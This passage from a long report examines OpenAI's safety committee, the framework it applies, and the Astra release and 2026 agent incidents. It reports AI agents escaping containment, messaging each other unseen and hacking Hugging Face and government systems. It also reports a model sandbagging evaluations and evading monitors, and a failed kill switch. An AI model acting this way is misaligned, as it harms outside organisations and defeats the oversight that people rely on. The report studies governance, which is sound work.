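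### From test results to a decision

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in 2023 and last revised it in April 2025. The framework covers three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can speed up AI research. In each area, OpenAI classes a model's capability as High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

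In cybersecurity, a High model removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well defended targets. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking a hardened target, given only a general goal.

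A High model needs the safeguards in place before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it could do serious damage while still inside the company.

A release then goes through these steps:

1. Staff test the model. They run automated benchmarks and also have experts try to get dangerous work out of it.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, studies the results. It determines which routes to harm are realistic, whether the model has crossed a threshold, and whether the safeguards are good enough.
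3. Management decides. The chief executive, or somebody he designates, makes the decision on release with the group's advice.
4. The SSC reviews the release and can hold it back.

The public knows least about the committee's own review. Kolter testified that the committee had asked for more data "prior to final review", so it evidently holds a final review before a launch and can question staff before then. Outsiders don't know how many days the committee has, which documents it reads, or whether its members vote.

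The committee's review may also cover more than the framework does. Kolter told O'Brien in November 2025 that the committee dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", and he included chatbots' effect on people's mental health. That is not one of the framework's three dangers, so OpenAI has no High or Critical level for it, and the committee has to rely on its own judgment.

### What the committee has to take on trust

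A capability test shows only what the testers managed to get out of a model. If they gave it poor tools, or stopped after a day when a real attacker would have kept going for a month, the score will be too low, and nobody can tell this from the score alone. Kolter has spent much of his career on this sort of problem and is well placed to ask how hard the testers tried, but he depends on staff for the answer.

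The newest models make test scores harder to trust, even for the staff, because a model may be able to produce a reassuring score on purpose. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI found this mainly in tests where researchers had pushed the model to evade monitoring, and Astra was otherwise better than its predecessor at respecting safety restrictions.

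The Safety Advisory Group also shapes the review by deciding which level applies. If the group rates a model High, the committee will naturally ask whether the safeguards suit that level. The committee could also question the rating itself, but its members would need the underlying results and time to go through them.

Managers decide when the committee sees a model. If they bring it two days before a planned launch, any question could delay the release, whereas a month before, the committee can ask the same questions without delaying anything. The number of delays is therefore a poor measure of how closely the committee looks, since a well-run company would have few of them.

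This would matter less if the committee could rely on a testing team with no stake in the launch. Kolter testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, including the preparedness team, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded that team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). The committee depends on the team's measurements, so a dispute about whether the team exists is awkward even if OpenAI is right.

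Outside evaluators could give the committee a second source of evidence. Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety, but the pilot programme OpenAI announced in November 2026 appears much more restrictive, according to Huo (2026) in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

### The rules the committee applies

The April 2025 framework predates the agreements with the attorneys general, and OpenAI had not updated it to match them by early September 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out in its assessment that month that the framework does not reflect the split between the Foundation and the Group, or the SSC's power to require safeguards and halt a release. The framework lets SSC members see how the process works, review decisions and ask management for reports. But it leaves reversing a decision to the full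 board, whereas the California memorandum gives the committee the power to halt a release.

The omission probably doesn't weaken the committee legally, since OpenAI can't cancel a promise to a state by failing to update its own policy. But it could matter in practice, because staff work from the framework, and an employee who checked it to see who can stop a launch would find an outdated answer.

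OpenAI had said it would review the framework at least once a year and update it if necessary. By September the document was 17 months old. OpenAI may have reviewed it on time and decided to change nothing, but that decision would be hard to defend because the text still described a corporate structure that no longer existed. The SSC is partly responsible, because it approves the framework and could have pressed for a version that described the committee's powers correctly.

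OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would update its Preparedness Framework, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face and Astra had come close to the Critical level (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". None of the nine posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November is a new Preparedness Framework, so the April 2025 version seems to be the latest, more than a year after the agreements.

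The September proposal, if OpenAI adopts it, could help the committee more than a corrected description of its powers would. The SSC would have a written argument to examine before a training run continued, when changing course is easier. At present, its clearest opportunity to intervene is at release.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to satisfy California's AI safety law, SB 53, and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Not For Private Gain calls the framework "watered-down" and identifies several commitments missing from it.

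| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches Critical | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties to evaluate models and stress-test safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards suffice | No such responsibility |
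| Models that only OpenAI's staff use | Covered | Largely not covered |

A company can have good reasons to promise less in a legal document than in its own policy, because it may have to defend every phrase in court. But a developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, and OpenAI wrote the narrower document to be that framework. The law therefore seems to give OpenAI little reason to keep the stricter promises in its own policy. That leaves the SSC as the main body inside the company that can insist on them.

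### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute in February 2026 showed how much can depend on who interprets the framework. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own safety policy.

Fortune reported at the time that the group's complaint concerned safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, such as by deceiving its developers or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project argued that the framework required these safeguards for any model at the High level in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had released this one without them. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when such a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work on its own for long periods. It said its tests and experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had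 found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense. A model that soon loses track of a task has less opportunity to carry out a plan of its own, so safeguards against such plans are less urgent. But outsiders who accept the reply have to trust the company's staff on nearly everything. Staff wrote the rule, interpreted it after finding it ambiguous, and ran the tests that showed the exception applied. They had no direct test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

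The SSC could have required the disputed safeguards as a precaution without deciding what the wording meant, because it can require safeguards even when a model has met the framework's requirements. It could also have told OpenAI to rewrite the sentence. It may have considered both options and agreed with the staff. GPT-5.3-Codex could be one of the two models whose delay the committee requested, since Kolter testified three months after its release, but nothing public indicates that it is.

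### GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the best-documented release since the committee gained its 2025 powers, because OpenAI announced most of the steps as they happened:

- On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. It expanded testing and slowed development.
- On 18 August it announced stricter security for its research and the rewrite of the framework.
- On 1 September it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and said the safeguards were sufficient for release.
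- On 3 September it released the model.

In the tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so they built a second test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI also had experts work with Astra to attack a hardened browser and operating system, and Astra broke through the defences of both. It was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical.

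As safeguards, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests, applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky, and restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It also added automated monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop an unauthorised action. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. That leaves about one prompt in twelve for the other layers to catch. OpenAI also built tests in which a model could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. Without the usual safeguards, Sol tried to break in during 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

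But Astra was also harder to monitor. In the *Safety overview*, OpenAI reported that the model had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. A reviewer therefore had to weigh the model's better behavior in tests against the weakening of one of the main tools for detecting bad behavior. The framework has no threshold that settles this question, and reasonable experts could disagree about it. A board committee chaired by an AI researcher ought to be useful for such decisions.

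The framework also gave little guidance on the safeguards a Critical model needs. OpenAI had left them out because it had promised to "further update" the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising its measures "at the moment of need", when the framework was meant to have standards ready in advance. The framework also commits OpenAI to stop developing any model it assesses as Critical. OpenAI paused part of its training in August, but restarted its largest run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating. It evidently thought that work could resume once new safeguards were in place, even though the framework did not yet specify them.

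In OpenAI's defence, precise safeguards are hard to write for a capability that no model has yet shown. The company also slowed down publicly, at some disadvantage to itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have searched less thoroughly for evidence that its model met the threshold.

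But almost nothing is on record about the SSC's part. OpenAI does not mention the committee in its posts of 1 and 3 September. It wrote that "we" delayed parts of Astra's development and that "we" believe the safeguards are sufficient, but "we" could mean the staff, the managers, the board or all of them. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release. Less is publicly known about what OpenAI told the committee.

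The committee's approval right under the agreements surely covers the release of Astra, OpenAI's first Critical model, so if OpenAI kept its promise to the states, the SSC approved it. CNMO's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese technology report, states that the committee had the final say on new models, including Astra. But it doesn't describe how the committee used that authority, so it adds little to the text of the agreements.

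Even if the committee approved the release, its role could have been anything from demanding the August slowdown, to asking for changes to a plan that management had already made, to simply agreeing with the staff. The Critical rating came only two days before the release, but OpenAI had raised the possibility of that rating 27 days before the release, so the committee could have been examining the evidence since then. It did not yet have the help of Christiano, who announced on 9 September, six days after the release, that he was joining.

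### Two requests for delay

In November 2025, O'Brien asked Kolter whether the SSC had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one. Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential, but he answered the question in court six months later.

Kolter testified that there were two times when "we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said that "many other times" the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also ended up delaying the model. He testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

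He did not say which models these were, when the committee made the requests, what had worried its members, or how long the delays lasted. It is also unclear whether OpenAI changed anything before releasing the models. The SSC had been overseeing launches for about 20 months by then, so both requests could predate the 2025 agreements. In that case they would show how the committee used its authority from OpenAI's board, but would not be evidence of whether the states' involvement made a difference. Astra cannot be one of the two models, because OpenAI's first public warning about it came in August.

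The words "sort of formally" are also odd, because a board committee normally acts by a vote or a written resolution, and it either has done so or hasn't. Kolter may just have been speaking loosely on the witness stand. But he also said "requested", the same mild verb he had used with O'Brien, although the memorandum lets the committee require a delay. Perhaps the committee has never needed to do more than ask.

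Kolter gave this evidence as a defence witness, and he is a director of the organisation Musk was suing. Musk had accused Altman and Brockman of putting profit before safety, so OpenAI had an interest in showing that somebody independent was checking its releases. Kolter told the court it had "not been my experience" that OpenAI put profit before safety, KTVU reported. None of this makes his account of the two requests doubtful, since he gave it under oath and OpenAI's records could contradict him if it were false. It does help explain why the account had so little detail, because a short and favourable one was enough for OpenAI's purposes. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, so the court never ruled on how well the committee works.

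The testimony still partly answers Weissman's complaint about the nonprofit's control. There is now evidence that a committee of the nonprofit has asked the company to wait, and that the company did. The committee also receives information early enough to act on it, at least sometimes. Not For Private Gain, which is usually critical of OpenAI, relied on this testimony to rate the company "compliant" with its promise about the halting power.

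Kolter's testimony counts against the possibility that the SSC approves everything without looking, but it doesn't establish whether the committee can stop a release that management wants to go ahead with. Its members may ask for a delay only when they expect management to agree, perhaps because engineers are still fixing something and the date was going to slip anyway. Or managers may respect the committee enough to accept decisions they dislike. The testimony fits both explanations equally well, since either would produce a few delays and no pushback.

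The length of the delays and what was at stake would help to tell them apart. If managers accepted a month's delay to OpenAI's main model without complaint while a competitor launched, that would be strong evidence of the committee's authority, because such a delay could do the company great harm. A three-day delay to a minor update would do very little harm, and Kolter's answer is consistent with either case.

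How often the committee stops something is only a partial measure of its effect, though. Managers who expect hard questions will run the extra test before the committee asks for it, and the delay then looks like their own decision. The August slowdown of Astra might be an example, or the committee might have had nothing to do with it. The many informal delays Kolter mentioned may also have done more for safety than the two formal ones, because a request for data may lead staff to a problem nobody had suspected, while a formal request usually means somebody has already found one.

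OpenAI could clear up much of this without revealing anything useful to an attacker or a competitor. It has promised the attorneys general that it will publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain has asked it to say in the first report when and how the SSC has required safeguards or delayed a model.

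## What part did the committee play in the 2026 incidents with OpenAI's agents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a long task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. These agents were looking for answers to a test of their hacking ability, and nobody had told them to attack anyone.

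A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, in a version with its safeguards reduced for the test. The prototype would never have reached the SSC for the final pre-launch review that Kolter described in court. The committee could have made a difference only earlier, through its oversight of how OpenAI trains and tests models, and far less is on record about that oversight.

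### Warning signs from May to July

On 12 May, agents that should have been working separately began leaving messages for one another. By 26 May, some had reached the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI noticed both problems at about that time, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company did not yet understand what they meant for containing its models. The leaders who dealt with a related emergency in July apparently did not know about the messages.

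The SSC's oversight of "model development" covered these earlier failures, though that doesn't mean someone should have called Kolter in May. Researchers often see models do odd things, and a board committee would learn very little from hearing about every case. But when a team sees agents get past a restriction, it knows the restriction doesn't work, and someone senior needs to know that too. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that it did not know whether anyone had told the SSC about the failures.

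On Saturday 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents taking the hacking test and saw that the agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop, according to Axios in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

No board committee could have made that decision, since its members don't answer security alerts at the weekend. The committee could have asked in advance who was allowed to let such a test continue and whom they had to inform. It is not known whether it did.

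A week later, the agents' activity caused an outage of the internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July and found that someone or something had gained administrator access to the service. Staff took it offline, rebuilt it, and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

If the committee could have changed the outcome at any single point, it was probably when the tests restarted, two days after the discovery of a compromise of that kind. Repairing a server is a job for engineers, but restarting the tests so soon meant accepting a risk to outsiders. The committee could reasonably have asked for a fuller explanation of the first escape before testing resumed. OpenAI has not disclosed who approved the restart or whether any director knew about it.

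The New York Times reported on 29 September that two employees had emailed top executives, months before the attack, to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security followed.

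If that account is right, the warning went well beyond the on-call staff, and the launch schedule was weighed against it. The promise to consider only the mission binds directors, so an executive who cited the schedule did not necessarily break it. Part of the committee's job is to notice when schedules are being put ahead of such warnings. But if the executives did not share the emails, Kolter may never have heard of them.

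The committee could not have known before 20 July that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, because the company did not know either. The agents broke in between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, after a new alert on its own network, and told the public on 21 July.

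### What OpenAI has said about the committee

The record begins on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) mentioned the SSC in its first disclosure. The company mentioned it again in an update a week later and at the end of its August technical report, and a spokesperson mentioned it in a statement to Fortune (2026).

| Date | What OpenAI stated | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | It was "regularly briefing" the SSC on new controls in its research systems and their impact | Whether the SSC had asked for any of the controls |
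| 24 July | It was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from" the SSC | What the oversight consisted of |
| 28 July | It would go through the finished review with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group | Whether either body could reject the findings |
| 26 August | The investigation and the repairs had been "subject to review" through its usual safety governance, which includes the SSC | Whether the SSC did the reviewing, and what it concluded |

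These statements show that the committee received briefings once OpenAI knew about the attack, but not that it knew anything beforehand. "Regularly" must also refer to a short period, since OpenAI had made the connection to Hugging Face only the day before.

OpenAI's August wording is the vaguest, although the company had had five weeks to be specific. In the report, OpenAI wrote that its teams had reported regularly to "executive leadership" during the response, but it described the SSC only in general terms, as providing independent oversight at board level. The accompanying blog post did not mention the committee. Neither document included a statement from Kolter, who had said in 2025 that the committee's proceedings are confidential. With several state investigations under way, lawyers would probably also have advised the committee's members to keep quiet.

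If the SSC oversaw this review, its members would be supervising an inquiry into their own work, because the review ought to establish what the committee knew before July and whether it should have asked for more. The outside advisers did not solve this problem because their tasks were narrower. The security company CrowdStrike helped check what the agents had done inside the various networks, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied how the models had behaved. In late August, OpenAI was still reviewing its own response procedures internally.

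OpenAI has been fairly frank about the signs it missed, though not quite consistent. It wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report published the same day it wrote that they "could have".

### Oversight before a release

The SSC's best-known power, halting a release, did not apply because there was no release. The harm came from a test OpenAI was running for its own information, and the people harmed were not its customers.

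The committee's right to approve the Group's actions on safety and security might have covered the decision to restart a hacking test after a compromise. Read literally, it seems to have required the Group to get the committee's approval on 7 July. But OpenAI's staff must make hundreds of such decisions, and a few directors could not approve them all. The contract between the Foundation and the Group presumably specifies which decisions need the committee's approval, but it is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether the restart was one of them.

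Reviewing models at launch would also have given the directors the wrong impression of this risk, because they would have examined reasonably good safeguards that were switched off where the agents escaped. OpenAI had run that test without the safeguards in its customers' versions because it wanted to measure the most that its models could do. When staff later repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and software, the models' tendency to break into other systems in some cases fell more than a hundredfold.

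To judge whether a model is fit for release, the SSC's members need staff to test it hard enough to find out what it can do, but harder tests are more dangerous. If the committee asks for more demanding tests, it also has to ask where OpenAI will run them and what will happen if the model gets out.

Monitoring was the other weakness. OpenAI's automated monitors already covered many of its large training runs and most of the coding agents its staff used, but not the tests from which these agents escaped. OpenAI estimates that the system it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

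That gap would have been hard for the board to see. In March 2026 OpenAI had published an account of how it monitored its internal coding agents, and a director who read it might well have assumed that the monitors covered everything risky. To find the gap, someone would have had to ask which runs had no monitor. An AI researcher is more likely than a lawyer or a general to think of that question, but no public evidence shows whether Kolter asked it.

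### The August pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was also keeping its largest planned training run on hold, along with much of its research on cyber capabilities and on Astra. Smaller training runs and product work continued.

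*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the attack had made them more urgent. The other reason was that Astra might be rated a Critical cyber risk.

OpenAI also changed its rules for monitoring:

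- Monitors now have to read the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it trains or takes a test with access to tools.
- The system should alert safety, security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying.
- For the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the run.

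The last rule reverses the judgment of 27 June, when the staff on call let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, uncertainty is itself a reason to stop. A board committee can sensibly insist on a general rule like this, since it settles in advance what a tired engineer should do at night.

It is not clear that the committee insisted on it. Forlini attributes the pause and the rules to the company, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained them to reporters. As with Astra's release, OpenAI did not describe the committee's part.

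OpenAI also promised to decide who can stop a run after an incident and who can approve restarting it. Its published plan did not give the SSC either role. That makes sense for stopping a run, which can't wait for a meeting. But restarting one after a serious escape is rarely so urgent that four or five directors couldn't review the case first.

### Further cases

The attack on Hugging Face was the worst of a series of incidents. On 18 June, nine days before the on-call staff let the hacking test continue, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, which held totals for health spending and drug subsidies. The government said the agent had not seen anyone's personal information. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public in September after a phone call with Altman and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according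 to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

OpenAI then disclosed that its agents had used the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. The agents had seen only public information, and the company found no sign of a compromise. The same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, most of them from May or June.

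The dates make the question about the committee harder to dismiss. Any one of these cases might have looked like a fluke, but a director who knew about all of them would have seen that OpenAI's methods for confining agents were failing. However, OpenAI found some of the cases only when it reviewed its records, so in June there may have been nobody who could have shown the SSC the pattern.

In late September, after the August reforms, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models for the second time in three months. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links this pause to a separate escape on 20 September, in which a research model got out of a restricted training environment and OpenAI's kill switch failed. By then the committee had been receiving briefings on the new controls for two months. One failure doesn't prove that the oversight was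 careless, since new controls often have faults. But it suggests that the committee should test such controls, or have somebody independent do so, before relying on management's description of them.

Days later OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. Unlike the attack on Hugging Face, this was a decision about a release, and the SSC has the power to halt releases. But the public explanation came from an employee and described other employees' views. Perhaps the staff stopped the launch before the committee had to, which would be a good sign. The committee may equally have asked for the delay and let the company announce it.

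### How far the committee is to blame

Not For Private Gain argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable and avoidable. It calls the attack a warning sign that the nonprofit may not be overseeing the company as closely as the 2025 agreements intended. Its review of OpenAI's promises rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions.

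The group concedes that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests. But it attributes those cases to an outside contractor's mistakes in setting up the tests, whereas OpenAI's agents found and exploited unknown flaws on their own. Of the three companies, only OpenAI had noticed its problem early and then failed to fix it properly. This weakens the excuse that nobody could have seen the attack coming, though it applies more to the staff than to the directors.

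Defenders of the committee can reply that a board committee sets policy and checks that managers carry it out, while employees run the tests. Its members have other jobs, and they see what management brings them. If they tried to supervise each test, they would slow the company down without knowing enough to improve the result. The warning of 27 June will also seem much more serious to an outsider who knows what happened next than it did to people who deal with security alerts all the time.

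This is a good defence of the committee over the decision on 27 June, and probably over May as well, but a weaker one over the arrangements behind those decisions. OpenAI itself blames weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings, and it had left a whole category of dangerous tests without the monitors it used elsewhere. Those are matters of policy, so they are the committee's business even on the modest view of its job. Its members had either accepted these arrangements, not looked into them, or asked for something better and not got it. The last possibility would reflect badly on the managers and fairly well on Kolter, but the public record doesn't show which of the three happened.

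### The states' response

State officials have more power than the public to find out what part the committee played. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. A coalition of 15 states also demanded an explanation. When Pennsylvania's attorney general announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that his state had joined, he described the experimental model as one that OpenAI had "released". OpenAI says it never released the model, and the slip matters here because a release would have brought the model before the SSC.

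Bonta is better placed than most of them because he negotiated the committee's powers. When he opened a formal investigation in September, he said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report. He served a subpoena at the end of that month and sued in November. Jennings could ask OpenAI the same questions on Delaware's behalf.

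Bonta's lawsuit is about what OpenAI did before any release. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. To prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, his lawyers will have to establish who at the company had heard about the escaping agents, and when. Because the Foundation is also a defendant, the lawyers have good reason to ask for the SSC's briefing papers from May, June and July.

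## Does the committee have the separateness, staff and information it needs?

Bonta's lawyers may establish what the committee knew that summer. Whether the committee can do better next time depends on how independent its members are of the business they oversee, who does the work between meetings, and how members learn of problems that managers have missed or don't want to raise.

### Directors on both boards

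At the start of September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had ten directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the Group's board. Not for Private Gain examined the ten and found that six had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

The table adds Paul Christiano, who joined on 9 September. When the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment, it named only him and Kolter as members of the SSC. The table also lists D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, who served on the committee at the time of the recapitalization, on the assumption that they are still members.

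| Director | SSC | Vote on the Group's board | Ties listed by Not for Private Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter | Chair | No | None |
| Paul Christiano | Member | No | Joined after the count |
| Adam D'Angelo | Presumably a member | Yes | Runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer |
| Paul Nakasone | Presumably a member | Yes | None |
| Nicole Seligman | Presumably a member | Yes | None |
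| Bret Taylor | – | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | – | Yes | Has invested in OpenAI partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | – | Yes | None |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | – | Yes | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | – | Yes | Leads Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
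| Robin Vince | – | Yes | Leads BNY, an OpenAI customer |

The committee has fewer of these ties than the rest of the board, although the list leaves out Kolter's own work for other companies. D'Angelo has the clearest ties, since he runs Quora and owns shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the California memorandum, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. As a customer, Quora wants OpenAI's newest models soon, and Cerebras shareholders benefit when OpenAI trains and runs more models, so both interests favour release. The mission-only rule forbids D'Angelo to weigh either interest in the committee's decisions. He may also step aside from some decisions, but OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders can't tell when he would have to.

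Altman is one of the directors who can change the committee, though he is not on it. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that he personally holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Most of that is in Helion, a fusion company that has been in talks to sell OpenAI electricity.

The agreements with the states require a majority of the Group's directors to be independent, but they let the Group's board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence. If the test excludes only managers and employees, Altman is the only director who fails it. Not for Private Gain called that reading too narrow and rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" because most of the directors have business ties that could affect their judgment when the mission conflicts with financial interests.

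Directors who sit on both boards know the company's budget and plans, and the Group's board is less likely to resist a safety decision that its own members helped to make. A fully separate board would have to rely even more on what managers chose to tell it. But shared directors have to notice when a discussion turns from business to safety. OpenAI promised annual training to help with this, which the Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide. It is not known whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer, which it would need if the committee and the Group disagreed about what the approval contract covers.

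### The second nonprofit-only director

The attorneys general had tried to reduce the overlap. Paragraph 14 of the California memorandum and paragraph 12 of the Delaware statement gave OpenAI until late October 2026, a year after the recapitalization, to have at least one director besides the SSC's chair serving only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 the Foundation appointed two new directors, Vélez and Vince, but put them on both boards.

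Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the deadline. Like Kolter, he attends the Group's board as an observer without a vote. (Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* says he joined both boards as a director, but the Foundation's announcement makes clear that he is only an observer on the Group's.) The Foundation did not say that he filled the required seat, though it linked his appointment in general terms to its commitments to the two states. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that he fills it, but complains that OpenAI did the bare minimum and that the timing, soon after the attack on Hugging Face, looks like public relations.

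The California memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP director", NFP being the nonprofit, and the word "current" is slightly ambiguous. On a strict reading, it could mean somebody who was already a director in October 2025 and who would have had to give up a seat on the Group's board, which would rule out Christiano. But it can just as easily mean a director in office when the year is up, and Not for Private Gain does not use the word when it summarises the duty for both states. The strict reading would also be odd, since a newcomer who has never been a director of the Group is more separate from it than somebody who has just resigned.

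Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and then worked for the US government on evaluating advanced models. He is still a senior adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but he will now stay out of all model evaluations and anything else involving OpenAI. This deals with the obvious conflict of interest, but it also takes one of the government's best-known experts off the work he was most qualified to do.

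In his statement on joining, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and said these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He thinks companies may soon automate AI research, perhaps within months and perhaps not for several years. Each improvement would then yield more and better automated researchers. He thinks six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago.

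Christiano also worries that developers train agents by rewarding them for results, because an agent may learn to seek power and hide what it has done if that brings more reward. He does not believe OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But he thinks a single developer can do a lot to reduce it, including by slowing down where necessary, and he wants to help OpenAI do so.

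A director who believes this will be hard to persuade that a month's delay is too long. Kolter also no longer has to judge the technical evidence alone, and Christiano knows about how training shapes what a model is trying to do, which most of Kolter's research does not cover. The two are still a minority. If the committee has five members, the three who are also directors of the Group can outvote them.

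Christiano wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He also holds that the world should judge developers on what outsiders can verify. By that standard, the appointment counts for little until OpenAI does something differently and others can check it.

### Who works for the committee

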